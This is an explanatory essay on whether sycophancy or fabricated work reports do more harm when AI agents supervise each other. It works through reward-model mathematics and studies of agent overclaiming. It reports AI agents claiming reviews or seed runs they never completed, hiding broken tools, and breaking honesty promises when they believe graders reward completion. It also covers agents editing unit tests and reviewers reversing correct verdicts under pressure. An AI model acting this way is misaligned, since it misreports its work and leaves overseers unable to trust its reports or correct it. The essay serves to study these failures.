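# Sycophancy or Fabricated Reports: Which Is the Greater Threat When AI Systems Supervise Other AI Systems' Work

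## What are the two failures, and where does each enter AI-supervised work?

AI supervision of AI work means that one AI system assigns, checks, scores or corrects what another AI system produces. Most of the systems involved are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. They usually run as agents: the model gets a goal and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and takes many steps on its own before it hands anything back. Companies use these arrangements to write software and run experiments, and also to build their next models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained Claude Opus 5 partly on "synthetic data generated by other models", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. (A system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a new model.)

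People check some of this work, but far from all of it. The fraction they check is the review share. The rest depends on AI systems giving each other honest reports and judgements, which two kinds of dishonesty can undermine: sycophancy, where a system slants its judgements to please its evaluator, and fabricated reports, which describe work that nobody did.

### A research team made of agents

Suppose a company has a team of AI agents testing whether a small language model answers factual questions more accurately when a filter removes low-quality web pages from its training data. A coordinating agent splits the project into tasks and assigns them to two workers, who train the model, test it and write up the results. A reviewer reads each write-up and approves it or sends it back, and the coordinator merges the approved ones into summaries. The human lead reads the summaries and about 5%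 of the write-ups, a fraction we call the review share. The company then adds every approved write-up, along with the steps that led to it, to the training data for its next model.

This is close to what people already build. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same three agent roles, calling them orchestrator, worker and critic, as a de facto standard for work that needs both many parallel subtasks and some quality control. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) documents an astronomy project in which an orchestrator worked with eight specialist agents and brought scientific and editorial decisions back to the human researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents more autonomy. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and iterated on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision,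 and they outperformed human researchers. Anthropic has also had Claude autonomously train other models to improve their scores on benchmarks of alignment failures, so agents' work could plausibly feed back into training too.

### What each failure looks like

Sycophancy is telling an overseer what it seems to want to hear, or what it will rate highly, at the expense of accuracy. An overseer is whoever judges the work: a person, another AI system, or a scoring model described below. In the example team, the human lead wrote in the project brief that she expects the filter to help and hopes to try it on larger models soon. A worker then reports a gain of 0.4 percentage points and notes that repeated runs without the filter differ from each other by about as much. Every figure in the write-up is true, but the reviewer, which has seen both numbers, wrongly calls the evidence encouraging and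 approves the larger experiment.

Some researchers define sycophancy more broadly than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it narrowly, as affirming a user's stated or implied position even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. The paper measures this by giving a model prompts that convey a false belief, scoring from 0 to 1 how strongly each answer endorses that belief, and averaging the scores. Broader definitions include undeserved praise and reluctance to push back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, has a metric called "Unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". The broader sense is probably more useful for teams of agents, because a reviewer seldom deals with a user who asserts something false and instead reviews a project with a hoped-for result.

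A fabricated report is a false statement that someone did a piece of work or obtained a result. For example, the coordinating agent asks for five training runs with different random seeds (the starting numbers that make otherwise identical runs come out differently). The worker does two, then writes that the filter helped in all five.

Narrower terms specify what evidence exposes such a statement. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines an overclaim as a statement in an agent's final report that it took an action, or reached a level of completion, when its own transcript shows otherwise. The transcript is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its work, so the worker above has overclaimed even if three more runs would have produced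 exactly the results it reported. The paper classes failure to mention a gap in the work as an omission, and counts both overclaims and omissions as misleading. In its tests, 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading in one way or the other. A false success is a claim contradicted by the state of the environment, as when a worker reports that a program is finished but the program doesn't start.

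Simple mistakes are neither sycophancy nor fabrication. Suppose the worker runs all five seeds, but a bug in its scoring script produces wrong numbers, which it reports in good faith. Its report still matches the transcript. Shapira and colleagues likewise exclude from their measure any mistakes a model would make without an opinion in the prompt to agree with.

Hallucination is harder to separate. The word covers plausible content with no basis in the model's input or in the world, such as a citation to an earlier study of the filter that doesn't exist. Smyth and colleagues distinguish hallucinations, which are checked against world knowledge or the input, from overclaims, which are checked against the agent's own tool records. That works most of the time, but Anthropic has separate metrics for "false completion claims" and "input hallucination", and the second includes misrepresenting tool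 output. A worker that misquotes its own test log could plausibly count under both.

Deliberate sabotage also requires an aim that runs against the project. An agent that corrupted the test data because it wanted the filter abandoned would be a saboteur. The failures of the reviewer and the worker above require no such aim, and there is little sign of one in practice so far. Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use of Fable 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions and no long-horizon strategic deception. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the same document ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

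### Where models pick up these habits

Much of a language model's behavior comes from a later stage of training, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Human scores are slow and expensive to collect, so developers gather a limited number of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers, and use them to train a second model to predict what people would prefer. This reward model assigns any answer y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y). In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The formula has no separate term for truth, so truth affects the score only to the extent that the people making the comparisons noticed it and cared about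 it.

An AI judge is a language model asked to score or approve another model's output, like the reviewer in the example team. Judges can also replace human raters in training, which is much cheaper, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the training target then becomes the judge's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. One small blind spot may be leniency toward models from the judge's own family. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, the model's scores were more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 if the prompt named Claude as the author.

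Approval-based training rewards an output for how good it looks to a human or AI rater. It is the obvious choice for fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and whose results experts may disagree about, such as deciding whether a 0.4-point gain justifies a larger experiment. Its association with sycophancy follows almost from the definition, because raters are overseers and the training maximises their approval. If raters favour answers that match their own views, the reward model learns that preference, and Shapira and colleagues show formally that training against the reward model can then amplify it.

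Outcome-based training rewards a final result that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests or a number that matches the known answer. It suits crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success. Flattery doesn't raise a test score, and Shapira and colleagues treat any bonus for agreement in this setting as an error in specifying the check. The weakness of this training is that it checks only the result, not how the model reached it. In Wang and colleagues' account, an honest derivation and an invented one can therefore earn the same reward, and the invented one may take less work.

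Anthropic describes a case from the training of Opus 5 in which the model faced a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat net into a cube. In its private reasoning, the model guessed that B was the usual answer to puzzles like this. In the text for the user, it explained that the diagonals had to meet at the shared edges, that only one option met this condition, and that the answer was B. A checker that looks only at the letter can't distinguish the guess from the analysis. Anthropic also observed some made-up execution output, file contents and citations among roughly one and a half million training episodes. These fabrications are closer to what the worker did with its five seeds.

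### A distorted verdict and a distorted statement

When the reviewer approves the 0.4-point gain, the coordinating agent treats the approval as permission to spend more computing time on the filter, which wastes some money. The approval also puts the write-up in the training set as an example of good work. If the company also uses the reviewer's scores as rewards, the next model learns to produce whatever drew the high score. In this way, a verdict distorted by sycophancy becomes feedback, even though the records contain no false sentences.

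The claim about five seeds instead goes from the worker to the coordinating agent, which copies it into the summary. The other worker, while planning the larger experiment, reads that the effect held in all five runs and skips the replication it would otherwise have done. Because it has only the summary and not the transcript that would expose the claim, it takes the fabricated statement as fact.

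There is some evidence that real coordinating agents don't always check claims from their subagents, the agents they launch to do parts of a job. When a Claude Mythos 5 instance reviewed a draft of the alignment section of the Opus 5 system card against internal records, it pointed to preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic judged the review broadly reasonable.

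*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors in the output of three systems that research a question and write a report with citations. It finds that subagents passed on mistakes they had received as input. The coordinating agent, however, was the source of 84.7% of the final-report errors in Nvidia's AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent concerned citations, so these figures are limited evidence about invented work, but they suggest that a false statement can enter at the coordinating agent as easily as at a subagent.

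The reviewer is meant to stop both problems, and how well it can do so depends on how much it differs from the agents it reviews. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends separating the critic from the worker because models are biased when they grade themselves. But a separate agent may still be the same model with different instructions, and *AI Agents as a Research Team* notes that specialist roles do not by themselves imply different underlying models or statistically independent judgements. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that debate between agents can reveal errors when they genuinely disagree, but that shared training can reduce genuine disagreement. A reviewer built on the worker's own model may well be convinced by the same write-ups as the worker.

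### False reports that aim to please

The two failures can overlap. A worker that ran two seeds but reports five most likely does so because five looks better to the reviewer. If so, the worker is also being sycophantic, since it is telling the reviewer what the reviewer will rate highly.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt calls the broader tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that across many kinds of task, the AI works towards appearing to have done a good job, even when this undermines something else it should care about. His account draws mostly on long, difficult projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported the task done without mentioning the errors the script had printed. In another, Greenblatt allowed an agent to stop only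 after it output a sentence certifying that it had gone through a checklist, and it sometimes output the sentence without having done so. Some write-ups even persuaded AI reviewers that had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place.

Greenblatt suspects this behavior comes from a jumble of heuristics that scored well in training, rather than intentional sabotage, and he mostly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. The agents usually admitted the gap when he asked them directly. He acknowledges that his use of the models is far from typical and that it's often hard to tell misalignment from lack of skill. But if he is right about the cause, fabrication can't be attributed only to outcome-based training, because a grader who can't check the work and relies on the write-up is rewarding reports that win its approval.

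*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence from an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. A late training checkpoint without safety training broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, compared with 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Fabrication can be described as sycophancy towards graders, but the distinction is still useful. Agents overclaimed even though Smyth and colleagues' prompts stated no opinion for them to echo, and a sycophantic reviewer can do harm without making a false statement of fact. The two failures also need different checks. For example, a worker might report three seeds it never ran because the reviewer has sent back thinner reports before, and the reviewer might approve the result because the lead is hoping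 for good news. Counting the runs in the transcript would quickly reveal the worker's fabrication. Deciding whether the reviewer should have called the evidence encouraging requires a second judge, ideally one who has never read the lead's brief.

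## How does sycophancy corrupt the feedback that trains AI systems?

In the usual account, sycophantic verdicts create a loop when they become training feedback. Raters pick the agreeable answer slightly too often, so the reward model scores agreement slightly higher, and the language model trained on those scores (the policy) comes to agree more. That model later helps train its successor, by grading answers or writing some of the training data, and passes the habit on. The evidence is considerably stronger on how optimisation responds to a biased reward than on where the bias comes from.

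### What raters and reward models favour

Most later work starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They found that five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. To find out why, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and then used a regression to predict which answer the rater had picked. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to pick an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. But the effects were small, with no single feature changing the probability that an answer was picked by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured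 truthful answers.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a well-written endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model was trained partly on ratings from an AI rather than people, although only for harmlessness.

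Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test in which the user suggests an answer and the reward model scores a right and a wrong reply. When the suggestion was wrong, every model favored the reply that agreed with the user in more than 24% of cases, and the worst did so in 63%. The researchers tried to remove the bias by editing the models' internal activations, but they couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or introducing some other drawback. This isn't very surprising, because users who suggest an answer are often right. Agreement is therefore a useful clue to quality, and a reward model that ignored it would probably make other mistakes.

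### How optimisation magnifies a small tilt

A developer doesn't want the policy to chase reward without limit, since it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this stage of training. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers. The ideal solution has an exact form:

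π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a β of 0.1 here is a β of 10 in their paper.)

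Suppose the base model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and each endorsement earns 0.2 more reward than each correction. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.39. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the share of endorsements rises from 20% to about 65%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward lead of 0.2 means that raters choose the endorsement over the correction about 55% of the time, so a slight preference among raters can more than triple how often the model endorses the false belief.

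The result depends heavily on the other numbers. If β is 0.2, the share reaches only about 40%. If β keeps its original value but the base model endorses the belief in 1% of its answers, the share rises to only about 7%. If the corrections have the 0.2 lead instead, optimisation reduces the share from 20% to about 3%, because the formula favours whichever answers have the lead, sycophantic or not.

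Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher over the base model's agreeing answers than over its corrections. Here r is the reward, and a larger β means lighter optimisation. Under light optimisation, the condition is simply that the agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

Under strong optimisation, a few extreme scores can reverse the outcome. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while a tenth of the corrections are brilliant and score 3 and the rest score 0, agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With weaker optimisation (β = 2), the policy becomes more agreeable, but with stronger optimisation (β = 0.5), the brilliant corrections dominate and it becomes less agreeable. A few very persuasive endorsements can likewise outweigh many decent corrections. A developer who looks only at average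 scores could therefore wrongly predict whether training will make the policy more or less agreeable.

The reward's bias toward agreement comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. Shapira and colleagues convert the raters' preference in each pair into log-odds and average them. If the average is positive, the reward model gives agreement the higher mean score. Agreement can win most comparisons and still get the lower mean score. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are negative, so its mean reward is lower.

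These results assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. The link from raters to rewards also assumes that people choose according to the formula used to fit the reward model. Shapira and colleagues relax this last assumption and show that the conclusion still holds if the raters' bias is large compared with the fitting error. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorems probably predict the direction of the change better than its size.

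Their experiments are mostly about direction too. For each question with a misleading hint from the user, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the hint and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, increasing the number of candidates raised sycophancy on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and lowered it on the others.

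Optimisation still helped on most prompts. The reward models were also small, at 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and the endorsements may have scored well partly because of their encouraging tone. Sharma and colleagues studied the much larger Claude 2 and found that picking the best of up to 32 answers with its reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning (training by repeated trial and reward) increased others.

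Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest λ that prevents endorsements from increasing is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the average exp(r/β) for endorsements to the average for corrections, or zero if the average for corrections is already higher. In the worked example, λ is 0.1 × log(7.39) = 0.2, which equals the undeserved lead, and the share of endorsements stays at 20%. The researchers prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the base model, the one trained with this λ is closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

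The penalty is neat, but it may be hard to use where it would matter most. It leaves the original 20% in place. It also needs a detector for agreement, which the policy could learn to get around with softer endorsements. Finally, it needs a way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. A developer can look that up for trivia questions, but nobody has an answer key for fuzzy tasks, like judging whether a 0.4-point gain is encouraging. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

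### Human data, examples and AI judges

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines how strongly three datasets of human comparisons that developers use favor agreement with the user. Because agreement is often correct, counting it isn't enough. The researchers therefore used an AI grader that first judged whether the user's claim was valid and then rated each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader matched human labels on roughly 92% of about 400 test items.

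In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues studied, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers from competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. In HH-RLHF the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. For those invalid claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured pushback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share the misconception in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure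 fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems right about raters in general. It's less reassuring about trained models, because optimisation acts on each kind of prompt separately and a preference of 55% was enough in the worked example. A dataset with only a mild average preference for agreement can still contain groups of prompts where raters strongly prefer agreement with false claims. The study also didn't train any models on the three datasets, so it doesn't show how much of the preference a trained model would learn.

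Some sycophancy appears before any reward model is involved. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 saved versions of models from five families, from the base model to the finished release. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. Every base model deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The models plausibly learned this from human writing, where professors tend to be right about their subject.

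Dropping an answer after the user objects has a different origin. Yao and colleagues found little of this in base models but found it in every later version, including those that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. So a biased reward model can't be the whole explanation. The examples may teach the habit, and if an earlier model wrote them, it could pass on its own tendency to back down even if no one scored any answers. The study tested fairly small models, and only on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how much this matters in the largest systems.

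A sycophantic model can also influence its successor when it serves as an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a training experiment on this. They chose 20 values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony, for example, favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also got a second rubric that prioritised roughly its opposite.

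The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, separately on each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote several answers, the judge scored them, and training made the above-average ones more likely. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics and 37.89% for a neutral judge. Emphasising a value led to more inappropriate agreement than the opposite rubric for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. The average gap was still growing when training stopped, having risen from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

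These effects are modest, and the researchers picked values that were likely to produce them. With 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it happens by accident. Such an accident is realistic, because a company that wants constructive reviews could easily ask a model to write a rubric for constructiveness, skim the result and start training. If the trained model then writes or applies the next rubric, the tilt could build up over several rounds, especially when people check little of the work.

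### When training rewards only results

Work by Højmark and colleagues on OpenAI's o3 suggests that a model can learn to please an overseer even when a company trains it on outcomes, such as whether its code passes unit tests (small programs that check what the code does).

When the grader rewards the right thing, a model trying to do the task looks the same as one trying to satisfy the grader. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 fictional documents, such as style guides and internal memos, and trained the model on them as if they were ordinary text. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, because a capable model might suspect a test.

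One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and subtracted one rate from the other:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users favour them and the grader doesn't)

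A positive gap means that the grader's wishes outweigh the users'. The two must conflict because, in preliminary tests with only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it, so a model that served users could look like one that served the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one o3 training run. They used three harmless choices of coding style and set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Between the earliest and latest checkpoints, the average gap shifted in the grader's favour in every pairing that included it, while the other pairings changed comparatively little. The shift was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on longer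 programming exercises.

They also tried the method on honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the work. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% or 9% of the time, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. The early checkpoint's rates differed much less, at 40% and 24%. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify reports for a regulator, showed the same pattern. Before it was given any of the fictional documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so it may have been assuming all along that the grader wanted finished tasks.

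Outcome-based training could plausibly produce sycophancy even if no rater enjoys agreement, because the tasks vary enormously but always come with a grader. A model can earn reward on nearly all of them by working out what the grader checks and supplying that. It gets the same score as a model that aims to do the task itself well, so training doesn't favour the model focused on the task, and where the check is flawed, training favours the one focused on the grader.

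The o3 results come from a single run, so they can't establish the cause alone. A more direct comparison tests two models before and after Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks with unit tests, where both learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. This is much stronger evidence of a link between outcome-based training and the grader gap, although the models could tamper with the checks. The tasks in both experiments were also short and simple compared with a research project.

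This result is mixed for AI supervision. A reviewer with this habit would attend to whoever scores it. If its score depends on the lead's satisfaction, it has a reason to approve what she hopes for. If its score depends on finding real errors, the same habit could make it diligent, just as the late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty. But the good behaviour may last only as long as the model believes someone is checking for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, warns that training such a model against misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what earns reward.

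### Giving way when challenged

Sycophancy can also distort feedback while a system is running, with no further training. Information about the user can trigger it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect. A project brief that describes the lead's beliefs and hopes might have a similar effect, though the study tested invented personal profiles, not briefs.

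Doubt can also trigger sycophancy. A person who can't check an AI system's work in detail will often question it instead, and a reviewing agent does much the same when it sends a result back. Questioning helps only if the system abandons wrong answers more readily than right ones. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested this with six older models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were genuine. A follow-up message then pressed the model on its answer.

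The models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and told to reconsider. When the message asserted the opposite of whatever they had answered, they reversed themselves in 15.5–34% of trials, and they abandoned a correct answer in 13–27.5% of all trials. Average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. In a separate condition, where nobody disagreed with them, the models listed reasons for and against their judgement before answering again, and accuracy still fell to about 57%.

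The paper's figures are not quite consistent. On average, the models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which should have reduced accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported drop is 6.3. If those percentages are correct, the models abandoned about 32% of their right answers and 15% of their wrong ones. If the accuracy figures and the total number of reversals are correct instead, they abandoned about 26% and 24%. Either way, a reversal did not indicate that the original answer was wrong, and it may have been weak evidence that it was right.

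People can barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, so a model with little to go on might reasonably defer. Despite the paper's title, the follow-up messages were also ordinary chat, without the tools or long tasks that agents have. But Yao and colleagues found something similar on questions where the models had firm answers. They sorted questions by how strongly each model favoured its own answer, then objected and named an alternative. Most of the post-trained models gave up their firmest answers nearly as often as their least firm ones. If they had been weighing the objection as evidence, they should have kept their firm answers more often.

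Questioning still works for an overseer who knows the subject, because she can judge the new answer on its merits. It works much less well for someone who relies on the model's reaction, as most people do when they supervise systems more expert than themselves. Jittham points out that a real correction looks the same as capitulation from the outside. A mistaken challenge can therefore leave the record worse than no challenge, by replacing a right answer with a wrong one that appears to have passed a check. Suppose the reviewer in the example team correctly rejects the 0.4-point gain as noise, and the lead, who was hoping for good news, asks whether the reviewer is sure. If the reviewer then changes its verdict, the approved write-up and the exchange that led to it go into the training data as an example of how to respond to feedback.

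## How often do AI agents report work they did not do?

A reviewer that gives way under pressure can do damage even when the reports it reads are accurate, and often they aren't. Researchers have measured inaccurate reporting in file reviews, tasks with broken tools, scientific projects and everyday programming, and found rates from under a quarter to over four fifths. The rates differ mostly because the studies count different things and set tasks of different difficulty. In most of the benchmarks, though, an agent that hasn't finished a job usually doesn't say so.

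### Reviews of files the agent never opened

The most direct evidence comes from OverclaimBench, a set of tests in which Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. The five scenarios are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's infrastructure settings (100), a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240), and a plan for a software team's next stretch of work based on its backlog (519). The prompt is neutral and asks the agent to state what its review covered. All the tools work, and even the largest folder fits in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model in the study.

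To find out what an agent had read, the researchers searched its tool outputs for lines that occur in only one file. They counted a file as touched if even one such line appeared, so this step needed no AI judgement. When an agent had missed at least one file, an AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's final report with the list of missed files and decided whether the report admitted the gap, omitted it or claimed full coverage. Touching a file is a very low bar. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent still read less than half of the lines.

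Twelve models each attempted every scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involve code, which leaves 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs, didn't mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. The first two groups count as misleading, which gives the 80.4% rate mentioned earlier. Misleading reports make up 54.6% of all 1,140 runs, and this is the more useful figure for someone who has just received a report and doesn't know whether the agent finished.

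Some overclaims were extreme. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions are harder to spot. A GPT-5.6-terra agent truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not mention that it had opened only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 showed that an honest report was possible when, in one proof review, it named the 113 unread proofs in one subfolder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

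Every model gave a misleading report in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports explicitly claimed full coverage, while Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 8 reports and did not mention the gap in 54. A ranking based only on explicit false claims would wrongly make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest model by far.

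Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how honestly a model reports an incomplete review. Capability can still affect how many misleading reports a reader receives. Claude Fable 5, the stronger model, was roughly as likely as Sonnet 5 to hide that a review was incomplete, but it touched every file in 47 of its 100 runs, while Sonnet 5 did so in only 25. As a result, Fable 5 produced 40 misleading reports and Sonnet 5 produced 62.

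### What the false claims conceal

The researchers planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents missed 58.2% of these defects in runs where they overclaimed, 42.0% in runs where they didn't mention the gap, and 32.4% in runs where they touched every file.

Agents missed defects mostly because they hadn't read all the relevant lines, not because they made false claims about their work. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Runs that admitted their gaps missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where defects are hard to find. But the readers of those reports knew there was more to check, whereas a reader who believes an overclaim has no reason to look again.

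A model can also truthfully report that it covered everything but overstate how carefully it checked. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof on its own, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. Their interpretation is that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text it was given. Such a failure would be hard to detect by counting opened files.

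### Does splitting the work help?

If one agent gets through too little of the folder, the obvious remedy is to use several. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 more runs with six Claude and GPT models. The agent had to use subagents in half of the runs and was not allowed to in the other half.

Delegating to subagents improved the work. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each condition. But 93.8% of the incomplete reviews with subagents were misleading, compared with 80.7% without them.

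Misleading reports fell from 46% of reviews without subagents (276 of 600) to 30.5% with them (183 of 600). The rate among unfinished reviews rose, but that doesn't necessarily mean delegation made the agents less honest. Some of the rise could be selection, since agents that would have admitted a gap may now have finished the job. Still, admissions fell from 66 to 12, which is worrying for anyone building a team of agents. A coordinating agent may not know what its subagents skipped, and it evidently doesn't often admit that it doesn't know.

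### How far to trust these numbers

Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that five scenarios is a small set. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. The most important limitation is that they used large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behavior. They therefore warn against applying the rates to agent tasks in general.

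The labels appear reliable. The researchers had the judge label each incomplete run eight times, and 91.1% got the same label every time. Most of the disagreement was over whether a report had overclaimed or merely omitted the gap, which does not affect the 80.4% figure. A model that suspected it was being tested might have behaved better than usual, in which case the true rates are higher.

### When the task cannot be done

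*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that could not have done what they reported, unlike those in OverclaimBench. It gave 11 models 200 tasks with something broken or missing, and counted a run as deceptive if the final report implied success while the record of the agent's actions showed failure. As with overclaims, this requires no judgement about intent.

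In the mildest cases, agents give unsupported answers. When their file-reading tool was disabled, agents answered without mentioning the problem 62.5% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the file opened but lacked the necessary information, they concealed this 76.4% of the time. One agent looked up a dose of the drug Xarelto, logged that it had found none, and then reported a specific number.

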